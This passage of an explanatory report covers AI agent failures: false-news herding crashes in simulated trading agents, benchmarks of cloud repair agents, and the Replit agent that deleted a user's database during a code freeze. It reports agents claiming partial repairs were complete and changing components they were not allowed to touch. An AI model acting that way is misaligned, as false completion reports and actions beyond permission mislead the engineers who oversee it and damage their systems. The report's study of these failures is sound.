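Estimates of the loss depend on how one values the tokens. The developer put it at about $450,000 and SolanaFloor at $441,000, both using the market price at the time. The recipient reportedly sold them all within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there weren't enough buyers for such a large sale. If the developer had needed to sell quickly, he might not have received much more.

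The mistake also drew attention to LOBSTAR, and the agent earned fees when people traded it. By the end of the weekend, its wallet reportedly held more than $300,000, six times what the developer had put in. The error was serious, but it's not clear that it left the agent's owner poorer.

Ordinary investors are unlikely to recover their losses through publicity. Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced trading agents for retail customers in 2026. Finder reviewed their disclosures and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation insures American brokerage accounts against assets going missing when a broker fails, but it would not repay a customer whose agent had bought the same 10 shares five times.

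## Could the errors of many trading agents move a market?

Knight Capital's software moved prices because it sent orders on a huge scale. An agent that manages one person's savings trades far less, so its errors could move a market only if many other agents traded the same way at about the same time.

Suppose hundreds of agents hold shares in company A, and a news service publishes a false report that regulators are investigating the company's accounts. Many of the agents read that service and run on the same language model, so they see the report within minutes of one another and interpret it alike. They sell, and the price falls. Agents that never saw the report now see the falling price and a loss on their own shares. If they take the fall as a sign that something is wrong with company A, they sell too, and the price falls further. Checking facts won't stop the second group of agents in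 this cascade, because the price really has fallen.

### False news that moved markets

Investors reacted to false news in much the same way long before language models could trade. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a former employee of the press release distributor Internet Wire, emailed the company a fake release claiming that the SEC was investigating the technology firm Emulex, that Emulex's chief executive had resigned and that the firm was lowering its earnings. Several news organizations republished it the next day. Over the following 16 minutes, investors traded 2.3 million shares and the price fell by almost $61, according to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*. CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000) reported a fall of more than 50%. The SEC (2000) put the temporary loss in Emulex's market value at $2.2 billion and said investors lost millions of dollars.

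Automated systems played a larger part in April 2013, when hackers posted a false message about President Obama from the Associated Press's Twitter account. Wang and Saxena (2026) say in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the message erased $136 billion of market value in minutes because these systems traded on it before anyone checked it.

On 7 April 2025, stock prices rose because of a false headline that White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said President Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. The earliest version that Euronews (2025) found came from an X account with about 800 followers. By about 10:12 a.m. in New York, people were cheering on the floor of the stock exchange, according to Michigan Public (2025). A minute later, the claim appeared on Walter Bloomberg, an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg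 News.

According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, a CNBC anchor read the claim aloud at about 10:15. CNBC had it on screen by 10:18 because an employee wrongly believed that colleagues had confirmed it, and Reuters published it at 10:20, citing CNBC. Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by more than 7%, then lost nearly all of the gain after the White House called the story fake. CNBC corrected the claim on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact.

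The cheering shows that people were following the rumor, but the news coverage doesn't show how much of the buying came from trading programs. By 10:20, an agent that required two sources could have found both CNBC and Reuters, although Reuters was only repeating CNBC.

### What the published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena studied whether agents built on language models would cope any better. They first reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, using a set of criteria they call FARSIGHT. Fourteen of the designs read news, and 12 used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, so one false story or one weakness in those models could affect most of the designs at once.

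None of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest setup. None of the papers described a system that both recorded where each news item came from and required a second source.

Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced a limit on losses or position size outside the language model. QuantAgent's code lacked both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. But these are research prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker. Anyone who connected one to a real account could add limits then, and American brokers must in any case block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits.

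The paper ratings also involve judgment. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same papers, 53% of its individual ratings differed from theirs. A control that a paper doesn't mention may still exist in a running system, and the review did not cover commercial products.

### How three models react to a false headline

The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 300 shares each and asked whether to buy, sell or hold. Each model made 324 decisions, half of them after seeing an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

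DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. They nearly always sold the whole position. DeepSeek and Luna also usually sold when the headline instead reported a weaker profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation.

Without a headline, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price had just fallen by 6% and its shares were already 3% below what it had paid. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money on its shares.

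Wang and Saxena also tested four real hoaxes. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013, without Obama's name | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Fake report of a Pentagon explosion, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |

On the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes, Luna nearly always held its shares and wrote that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the 2013 Associated Press tweet included Obama's name, often because it recognized the hoax, which it couldn't do with a new one. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases.

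These reactions are much stronger than those in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, where bad headlines hardly affected how often agents sold. The agents in that study managed whole portfolios and read ordinary company news, whereas Wang and Saxena's models saw one stock and one alarming claim, which they had no tool to check. Their test shows how models may react to dramatic news they can't verify, but it probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary headline.

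### One headline and 400 agents

The researchers simulated a market for one stock worth $100 to see how these decisions could affect its price. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Value traders, who know what the stock is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each order moves the price more when the market is already volatile.

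With 400 agents, about 373 see the false headline. If they all sell, 112,000 shares reach the market within four minutes, or about 467 a second. The market's value traders buy at that rate only when the price is almost $6 below the stock's true value. At its lowest point, the price had actually fallen by about 9.6% on average, probably because the orders arrived unevenly and the market became more sensitive as it fell. Slower selling lowered the price much less, by only 2.6% when a single seller spread 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

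The researchers counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. One false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the agents followed. In the run that Wang and Saxena describe in detail, the price recovered within minutes, but the agents had already sold at low prices. In runs with 400 agents, the agents' owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping the shares.

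In a separate experiment without false news, a large outside seller pushed the price down by 9.2%, about as far as in the American flash crash of 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the fall grew to 17.3%, because the agents treated the falling price and their own losses as reasons to sell. With Gemini agents it grew only to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9%.

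In most runs, the simulated agents acted on stored answers from the models. As a check, Wang and Saxena had Luna decide live after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all 5 runs with 400, which matched the results from the stored answers.

### Which controls stopped the crashes?

The researchers tested three controls that work outside the language model:

- **A fast halt.** Software freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
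- **Hard limits.** Software caps each agent at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- **A second source.** An agent can act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

The table gives the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
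| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source worked against the false headline but not against the outside crash, where the agents were reacting to a real fall in price. The check also depends on the second source being independent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of the headline runs crashed.

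The hard limits stop an agent from trading, but they don't sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena used a stop-loss that sold an agent's shares after the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests. Each round of sales pushed more agents past the 3% loss, and those agents sold too.

The fast halt also stopped trading when nothing was wrong. In an hour without a shock, it triggered an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, whose purchases moved the price more.

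American exchanges already pause trading in a large stock if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds. That pause never started in 300 headline runs of the simulation, because the agents sold over four minutes and the exchange's five-minute average fell along with the price. The pause did start in the outside crash, where it reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%.

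The controls may work less well in practice than in these simulations, because the simulated value traders always know the stock's true value and keep buying when the price is below it. In a real crash, investors may not know whether the headline is false, and some may wait instead of buying.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

In this simulation, the agents sell everything in one order, act within the same few minutes and respond alike, which makes a crash more likely. Wang and Saxena changed these assumptions one at a time. The table shows the share of headline runs that ended in a crash. All the runs used DeepSeek agents except in one case, which used a mixture of the three models.

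| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 93% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |
| Agents use a mixture of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Agents follow five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |
| The headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
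| Value traders buy twice as much | 0% | 100% |

Timing mattered most. Real agents don't all work at the same pace, and when the agents' intervals in these runs varied, 400 agents usually didn't cause a crash. But 600 agents still caused a crash in 97% of runs. Using three different models hardly helped, because all of them tended to sell in response to the headline.

The number of agents needed to cause a crash also depends on how much selling the market can absorb. Wang and Saxena compare their simulated market to the market for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents, which they note is about 1% of the agent accounts that the American broker Robinhood reported in September 2026.

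That comparison counts accounts but ignores how much money each one holds. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, so 1,500 of them would hold $45 million. Real accounts may hold much less, and their owners choose different stocks. In a real market, faster programs would also react to the headline before an agent that needs four minutes to decide, so the agents might worsen a fall instead of starting one.

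### Would hallucinations happen at the same time?

Unlike a fake headline, which gives every agent the same false information, a hallucination starts in one agent. If each of the 400 agents had a 1% chance per four-minute round of inventing a reason to sell all its shares, and these errors were independent, about four agents would sell a total of 1,200 shares in a round. The value traders would buy those shares with the price falling about six cents, and other agents might invent reasons to buy. In the simulation runs with 200 agents, about 187 saw the fake headline, and the market crashed in most runs. For a similar crash, nearly half of the 400 agents would have to make the same mistake within four minutes.

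Trading agents' errors are very unlikely to move a market if they concern each agent's own history, as when the TradeTrap agent reasoned about nine Apple shares it had already sold. Agents trading for other accounts have different histories, so they have no particular reason to make the same mistake about Apple at the same time.

A misreading of a public document could spread more widely. If a company publishes a confusing announcement, thousands of agents on the same model may read it within minutes and misread it in the same way. Wang and Saxena cite a study of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests in that study, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models. Some matches would happen by chance, especially on multiple-choice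 questions, but the result suggests that using several models may not make their mistakes independent.

Wang and Saxena didn't test this possibility, because they supplied every false headline themselves. To measure it, researchers could give many agents the same genuine announcements and record how often they make the same mistake in the same direction. Until then, a planted falsehood or a fault in a shared data service is a more plausible cause of a market-wide error than a spontaneous hallucination.

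### How far has deployment gone?

In late May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents, which can trade without a person approving each transaction. Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information, compared with 27.7 million customers overall. The 150,000 accounts reported by September would equal about half a percent of that customer base. Each agent trades in a separate account and can spend only the money its owner has deposited there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). This spending limit does not prevent many agents from selling at once.

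Professional trading firms manage far more money but seem to be more cautious. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that they mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added in *Agents of change* (2026) that this "could change quickly".

### Warnings from the Bank of England and Congress

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) said that risks from AI were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. The committee asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. It had concluded that firms were not yet using AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning*. In April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was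 running simulations focused on herding, in which many traders make similar trades and may amplify a selloff.

In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents could increase volatility if they responded to the same triggers in similar ways. She asked whether markets might need kill switches that could stop trading everywhere if faulty AI caused a "market meltdown". Wang and Saxena write that the Bank warned that agents could trigger a meltdown, but Breeden raised the possibility without estimating how likely it was. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) are also simulating agents that manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) listed that work as ongoing as of June.

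On 23 June seven House Democrats sent 13 questions about trading agents to Paul Atkins, the chairman of the SEC. In the letter, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), they warned that agents trained on similar data could make "correlated trading decisions". They asked whether the SEC had evaluated the risk of herding and, separately, whether it had assessed the risk that agents could act on hallucinated information or social media rumors. They also asked who would be liable for an agent's trades, and requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August.

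### Why the danger may be small

Some experiments suggest that language models are less prone to herding than people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the agents relied more on a stock's underlying value than human traders did and didn't produce the large bubbles that people create. Agents like these could steady a market when other traders herd.

But judging a stock by its underlying value offers little protection against a false report about that value. An agent that believed a false report of accounting fraud might sell, which might be sensible if the report were true. The same study found that the agents' strategies varied less than people's, which could be a weakness if the agents all received the same false report.

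Agents might also become more varied as people adapt them to their own goals. According to a Bank policy paper covered in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, AI is likely to worsen herding in some conditions, but more personalized strategies could reduce it. Wang and Saxena's results partly support both views. Giving agents five different investing styles prevented nearly all the headline crashes with 200 agents but none with 400. Luna agents had not reacted to falling prices until some were told to follow market trends. With 400 of these more varied Luna agents, the outside crash deepened from 9.2% to 12.7%.

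## How well do agents diagnose and repair cloud systems, and when do they make things worse?

A cloud operations agent can do wide harm by itself, because thousands of customers may depend on the production system it changes. By contrast, a trading agent can usually move a market only if many others make the same mistake.

Agents' test results vary widely with the conditions. On one set of realistic incidents, the strongest current models made a lasting repair in more than half of their attempts. In a harder test with cheaper models and about sixty overlapping faults, agents repaired almost nothing, and some left users worse off than if nobody had touched the system.

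A repair can fail even when the agent hasn't hallucinated. Sometimes the agent correctly identifies the cause but picks the wrong remedy, and sometimes the data fit several causes equally well.

### One fault, from alert to check

In this invented example, an online shop's payment service converts prices by calling a separate currency service. At 10:00 an engineer changes a setting and mistypes the currency service's address, so payments in foreign currencies fail. A good response has four stages:

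1. **Alert.** At 10:03 monitoring software raises an alert because 12% of payments are failing.
2. **Diagnosis.** The agent looks at which payments are failing and finds that all of them are in foreign currencies. It then looks at what changed just before the failures and finds the new address.
3. **Repair.** The agent restores the old address.
4. **Check.** It confirms that foreign payments go through again, and watches for a few minutes to see that nothing else has broken.

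Suppose the agent instead notices that the ten copies of the payment service are using 85% of their memory. Their memory use reaches that level every morning, but the agent concludes that the service is overloaded and doubles the number of copies.

Each copy opens ten connections to the shop's database, which accepts 150 at once. Before the repair, the payment service used 100 connections and other services used 40. Now they need 240 in total, so the database refuses 90.

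| Time | What the agent does | What happens to the shop | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | Doubles the copies of the payment service | The database refuses connections, and some customers can't log in | The overload has spread to the database |
| 10:10 | Restarts the database | The whole shop goes offline for two minutes, then the database refuses connections again | The database is too small |

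Foreign payments are still failing because the address is still wrong. The agent has now mistaken the side effects of its own repair for part of the original fault, and each new symptom seems to confirm the false diagnosis.

The agent could have caught the mistake from its history, which shows that the database errors began just after it added ten extra copies. After correcting the diagnosis, it would still have to remove those copies.

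This example is an illustration, since none of the studies below reports this exact sequence. But the studies do show agents fixating on the first abnormal reading, repairing things that were never broken, and declaring success too early.

### How often do agents find the cause?

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested root cause analysis but not repair. It ran six open models through 48,000 simulated cases, varying the method and form of input across 300 recorded faults. In each case, the model received the alerts from a single fault and information about how the system's parts were connected, then gave three ranked guesses about the fault's location and type.

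The best model overall was a version of Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters. On a system with 24 parts, at least one of its three guesses correctly identified both the location and type of the fault in up to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for random guessing. On a system with 60 parts, the figure was up to 9%, compared with 0.4% for random guessing.

Letting the models investigate with tools didn't reliably improve their diagnoses compared with giving them all the information at once. The smallest model, Llama 3.2, did worse with tools. On the smaller system, it located the fault in 31% of cases when it answered in one pass, 23% when it worked step by step, and 5% when it had to write a plan and follow it. The last result was so low largely because most of those runs ended in errors, such as exceeding the step limit.

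More data could also make the models less accurate. They often did better without alerts about calls between services. With those alerts, they tended to follow the calls and overlook other connections, such as which programs shared a server.

#### Which reasoning failures predict a wrong answer?

Riddell's team listed 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 of the runs. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled runs and largely agreed with GPT-5's labels. The table applies five of the failures to the payment example.

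| Reasoning failure | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Fixation on one hypothesis | The agent settles on overload and never looks at recent changes |
| Stalling | It keeps checking memory use without learning anything new |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | It looks at memory but not at which payments are failing |
| Failure to update | It still blames overload after the extra copies have made no difference |
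| Invented evidence | It cites an "out of memory" error that appears in no log |

Fixation, stalling, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update were the clearest predictors of a wrong answer. Accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower when one of them was present. Invented evidence, the plainest case of hallucination in the table, was not one of these four, although it belonged to the group of failures that was most common on average.

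The researchers' counting method may have hidden some of the harm from invented evidence. They marked a run as correct if any of its three guesses was right, and as containing invented evidence if any guess relied on it. Because the task required three guesses, a model could be right with its first and then invent support for its third. Arbitrary choice of evidence was counted the same way, however, and its harm was still apparent.

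These are also only associations, since a difficult fault could cause both the fixation and the wrong answer. In step-by-step runs, agents that treated imagined tool results as real even tended to make better guesses, but they gave worse accounts of how the fault had spread.

Riddell and colleagues suggest that compounding errors may help explain why working step by step didn't improve accuracy. Runs with tools contained slightly more kinds of failure on average (5.1 and 4.8) than one-pass answers (4.6), and an early mistake may have led to others. The researchers call this explanation plausible but didn't test it.

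The six models were far weaker than today's leading ones, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well current agents perform. The list of failures remains more relevant, since tests of newer models also find fixation.

### When the data don't settle the question

A wrong diagnosis can also come from data that don't single out one cause. OpenRCA, a public collection of recorded failures, is hard partly for this reason. For each failure, a model gets about two gigabytes of logs and measurements covering half an hour. It has to identify the faulty component, the reason for the fault, the time it began, or some combination of these.

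Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, audited the mistakes of an agent built on GPT-5.2 that had fully solved only 12 of 70 cases from one of OpenRCA's systems. They gave a second agent the right answers and had it search the data for evidence that led to them. They counted the first agent's mistake as a reasoning failure if the second found a sound chain of evidence, and counted the data as ambiguous if it found none.

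The faulty component had abnormal readings in 69 of the 70 cases, and in 65 they appeared within a minute of the fault's start. But healthy components can have abnormal readings too, and an agent that already knows the answer can argue for it with evidence that wouldn't convince anyone else. Gopal and Krishnan therefore treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum. Ambiguity was most common when the agent had to name the reason for the fault.

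#### Missing knowledge and a misleading instruction

Gopal and Krishnan also used the audited cases to write rules about which readings point to which faults. On 78 cases from a second, similar system, these rules raised the number solved from 11 to 28. Many of the earlier mistakes may therefore have happened because the agents didn't know how to read the system's data.

One of the agent's original instructions, to favour the component whose abnormal readings began first, also seems to have caused mistakes. Without that instruction or the new rules, the agent solved 19 of the 78 cases instead of 11, although this was a single run.

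Gopal and Krishnan suggest that many recordings begin while the system is still recovering from the previous fault, so the earliest abnormal readings may be unrelated to the current one. They haven't tested this directly. If they are right, the agent mistook leftover symptoms for part of a new fault, much as in the payment example, though here the symptoms came from an earlier fault rather than the agent's own repair. The false diagnosis would then come from a bad instruction rather than a hallucination.

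Agents can also name the right cause without good evidence. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) notes that on Cloud-OpsBench, which uses saved snapshots of failing systems, accuracy was 76% but a measure of whether the evidence supported the diagnosis reached only 38%. It also cites ORCA-bench, a similar test in which the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. A lucky guess scores as well as a sound diagnosis on a test of recorded data, but on a live system it does little to help the agent choose a repair.

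### Repairs after a right or wrong diagnosis

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents diagnose and repair live systems. Its 90 problems are set in applications that run on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many servers. An agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model grades against a checklist. It then attempts a repair without being told whether its diagnosis was right, and ordinary software checks whether the system has recovered.

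The researchers tried four combinations of agent and model, with three runs per problem. Stratus is an agent designed for this kind of work, while Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In half of the runs, the researchers added noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that cleared up by themselves. The table shows how often the repair succeeded.

| Agent and model | Right diagnosis | Right diagnosis, with noise | Wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis, with noise |
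|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 77% | 62% | 44% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 70% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 86% | 54% | 60% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 78% | 35% | 39% |

Repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of cases after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Wrong diagnoses probably caused some of that gap, but the table can't show how much, because faults that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair.

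#### How agents recovered

More surprisingly, repairs often worked after a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found two common reasons. Sometimes the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied a standard remedy that worked. In other cases the failure persisted, so the agent formed a new hypothesis and tried again.

Retrying was most visible in Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which can undo a failed repair before trying another. In runs without noise, it averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. It also inspected the system more, running about 66 read-only commands instead of 17. With noise, it made about 1.6 attempts either way, and its success rate after a wrong diagnosis fell from 62% to 44%. Retrying may therefore explain much of its success without noise. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 hardly retried more after a wrong diagnosis than after a right one, with or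 without noise.

Undoing a failed repair helps even if the agent knows no more when it tries again. In the payment example, undoing the repair would have removed the ten extra copies and let customers log in again.

#### Fixation on the first abnormal reading

When agents didn't recover, they had often settled on the first plausible problem they saw. In one SREGym scenario, a shop's website lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the website component in any run. Stratus wrongly blamed another component's low memory limit, and Claude Code wrongly blamed the software that records how requests travel through the system.

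In another scenario, someone had set the wrong password on a database. The agents could see that a basic connection to the database worked while the application's connection failed, which should have suggested a login problem. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still blamed a shortage of memory.

A third scenario comes closest to a hallucination that leads to a useless repair. A bad setting was making programs spend too much time clearing unused memory. The agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. It proposed repairs to this nonexistent rule and never restarted the programs causing the delay.

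Noise lowered all four combinations' success at diagnosis by 2 to 11 percentage points. In several runs, the agent found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

### A right diagnosis and a bad repair

An agent can identify the cause correctly and still choose the wrong repair. Fu and colleagues report that in R2Act, a 2026 test by Qi and colleagues, agents chose an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. They also cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

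Incident-Arena is the only test discussed here that covers current leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It has 20 tasks based on three realistic applications: an online shop, a business management system and a chat service similar to Slack. An agent has one hour to fix each incident.

To pass, an agent must leave the service working properly under continued traffic for three minutes after it finishes. The repair must also last, so the software restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, depending on the task. Restarting a program to clear an alert doesn't count if the fault comes back. The software also checks that the agent has protected the stored data and changed only what it was allowed to change.

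GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 59% of its attempts across all reasoning-effort settings, and about 64% at its best setting. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 44%, and Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 26%. There were only 20 tasks, so the gap between the top two could be due to chance.

#### Why correct fixes still failed

The agents usually took their first correct action quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with usable records, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those runs still failed.

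About half of the 672 failed only because the service wasn't healthy during the final check. Some agents declared success while a repair was still taking effect, for example while a service was restarting. More often, the fault had left damage that the agent never cleared up, such as duplicate records or a long queue of unfinished work.

Nearly all of the rest failed a safety check, even though the agent had taken every correct action. In 145 runs, the agent moved scheduled maintenance to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it corrected the limit on database connections, then raised it too far.

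After a complete fix, agents that made no further changes passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept changing the system. The extra changes may not have caused all of this difference, since an agent has more reason to continue if it can see that something is still wrong.

Agents also declared partial repairs complete. Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault, and in 595 runs on those tasks the agent took only some of the necessary actions. In 549 of those runs it reported that it had finished, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Such a report falsely describes the state of the system, and in real operations it might persuade an engineer to stop investigating.

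Fu and colleagues don't grade diagnoses, so their results can't show exactly how many failures began with a false one. In 448 failures, the agent changed something it wasn't allowed to change. The records show what it changed in 439 of these, and in 261 of those 439, the agent changed a different part of the system from the one with the fault. Those agents may well have misdiagnosed the problem.

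Extra reasoning helped little. Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest effort setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average cost of a run more than doubled.

### When is an agent worse than no agent?

A repair can interrupt a service that was working. To account for such harm, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared running an agent with doing nothing in *SRE-Marathon*. In each run, about sixty faults arrive over an hour, and then no new ones arrive for half an hour. On average, about six faults are active at once, with peaks of 10 or 11. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

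The agent gets a turn every two minutes and must work out for itself which alerts belong together. The researchers measure harm to users by counting requests that fail or take longer than 2.5 seconds, then comparing that count with the count from a run with the same faults and no agent.

They tested nine methods that used a language model, each with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and one that followed fixed rules. In the table, 100 is the harm to users with no agent, and higher numbers mean more harm. Each figure is the average of three runs, one per application.

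| Method | What it is | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Makes one plan per turn from retrieved data | 150.5 | 93.5 |
| COCA | Diagnosis method that uses program code | 132.3 | 87.6 |
| Codex | OpenAI's coding agent | 131.7 | 85.6 |
| OpsMem | Diagnosis method with stored memory | 124.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent | 103.1 | 80.7 |
| OpenSRE | Open-source operations agent | 99.7 | 92.5 |
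| ORBIT | Agent that keeps detailed records between turns | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| Keep-agent | Rules group the alerts, then a model plans repairs | 92.1 | 84.5 |
| ReAct | Simple step-by-step agent | 86.9 | 100.8 |
| Runbook | Fixed rules, no language model | 111.0 | 111.0 |

With Kimi K2.5, four methods left users between 24% and 50% worse off than taking no action, but the same four reduced harm with GPT-5.6 Luna. ReAct clearly improved outcomes with Kimi K2.5 but didn't improve them with Luna. An operator therefore can't judge a method's safety without knowing which model runs it.

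#### How much of the difference is chance?

Some of these differences may come from variation between runs. ORBIT never changed anything in the system, yet it scored 92.8 and 98.6 instead of 100. OpsMem took only five actions in its three runs with Kimi K2.5 and scored 124.3. Either a few of those actions did a lot of damage, or the harm would have been higher than in the comparison run even without them.

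RAG's score of 150.5 is stronger evidence of harm, because RAG took 68 actions with Kimi K2.5 and nearly half of them targeted services that had no active fault. The number of misdirected actions doesn't explain the harm by itself, though, because Keep-agent took 69 actions with almost the same share off target, and its users were slightly better off than with no agent.

#### Harm without hallucination

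Like Knight Capital's order router, Runbook made matters worse without a language model. It follows a fixed table of responses, such as restoring the previous version of a service when requests fail and restarting programs that have stopped working. It took 179 actions, more than any other method in the Kimi K2.5 comparison, but only four reached a fault that was later repaired. Users were 11% worse off than if it had done nothing.

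Its mistake was to apply a standard remedy without checking whether it suited the fault. Agents with language models did much the same. The ones that acted regularly could usually reach a service with an active fault, but they chose a remedy that didn't work. In one run, Claude Code correctly identified a service that had received a bad update. It tried two changes to the settings that had no effect, and the safety software rejected a third change. It then restored the previous version, but this repair came too late to count because the benchmark was about to remove the fault.

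#### Too many faults and too little time

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, partly because repairs were too slow. Even the fastest method took a median of almost seven minutes for a successful repair, and some faults lasted only four minutes.

Tian and colleagues designed the schedule to put agents under pressure, not to resemble a typical hour at a real company. They also chose cheaper models and note that neither is the most capable available. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do more good than harm under the same load.

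The ReAct agent with Kimi K2.5 did much better on shorter runs. It repaired 50% of faults when a run contained five, 18% when it contained ten, and 0.6% in the full test. This fits the idea that overlapping faults overwhelm an agent, but the shorter runs also differed in other ways, most importantly that each fault stayed in place until the end of the run, which gave the agent much longer to find a repair that worked.

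## What do the reported failures of agents in live computer systems show?

In a benchmark, the researchers know which fault they planted and can read every command the agent ran. After a failure at a real company, outsiders usually have only a few public statements, from people who may disagree about who was to blame.

Four failures of AI agents in live computer systems drew wide attention between July 2025 and April 2026. A false premise probably played some part in three of them. Nobody has published evidence of one in the fourth, the disruption linked to Amazon's Kiro tool. None of the four clearly shows an error growing over many steps, as it does when a trading agent keeps buying shares it already holds.

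### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for business software companies, had spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He had told it to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing without his permission, but on 18 July he learned that the database was empty.

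The agent may have treated the database as empty before it deleted anything. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that it acted after detecting what looked like an empty database. A database search can return nothing because of a typing error, for example, and an agent that accepted the result without checking might conclude that there was no data to protect. But this account seems to rest on the agent's later messages to Lemkin, which also included the claim that it had "panicked". Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack notes, so outsiders can't check what the agent saw.

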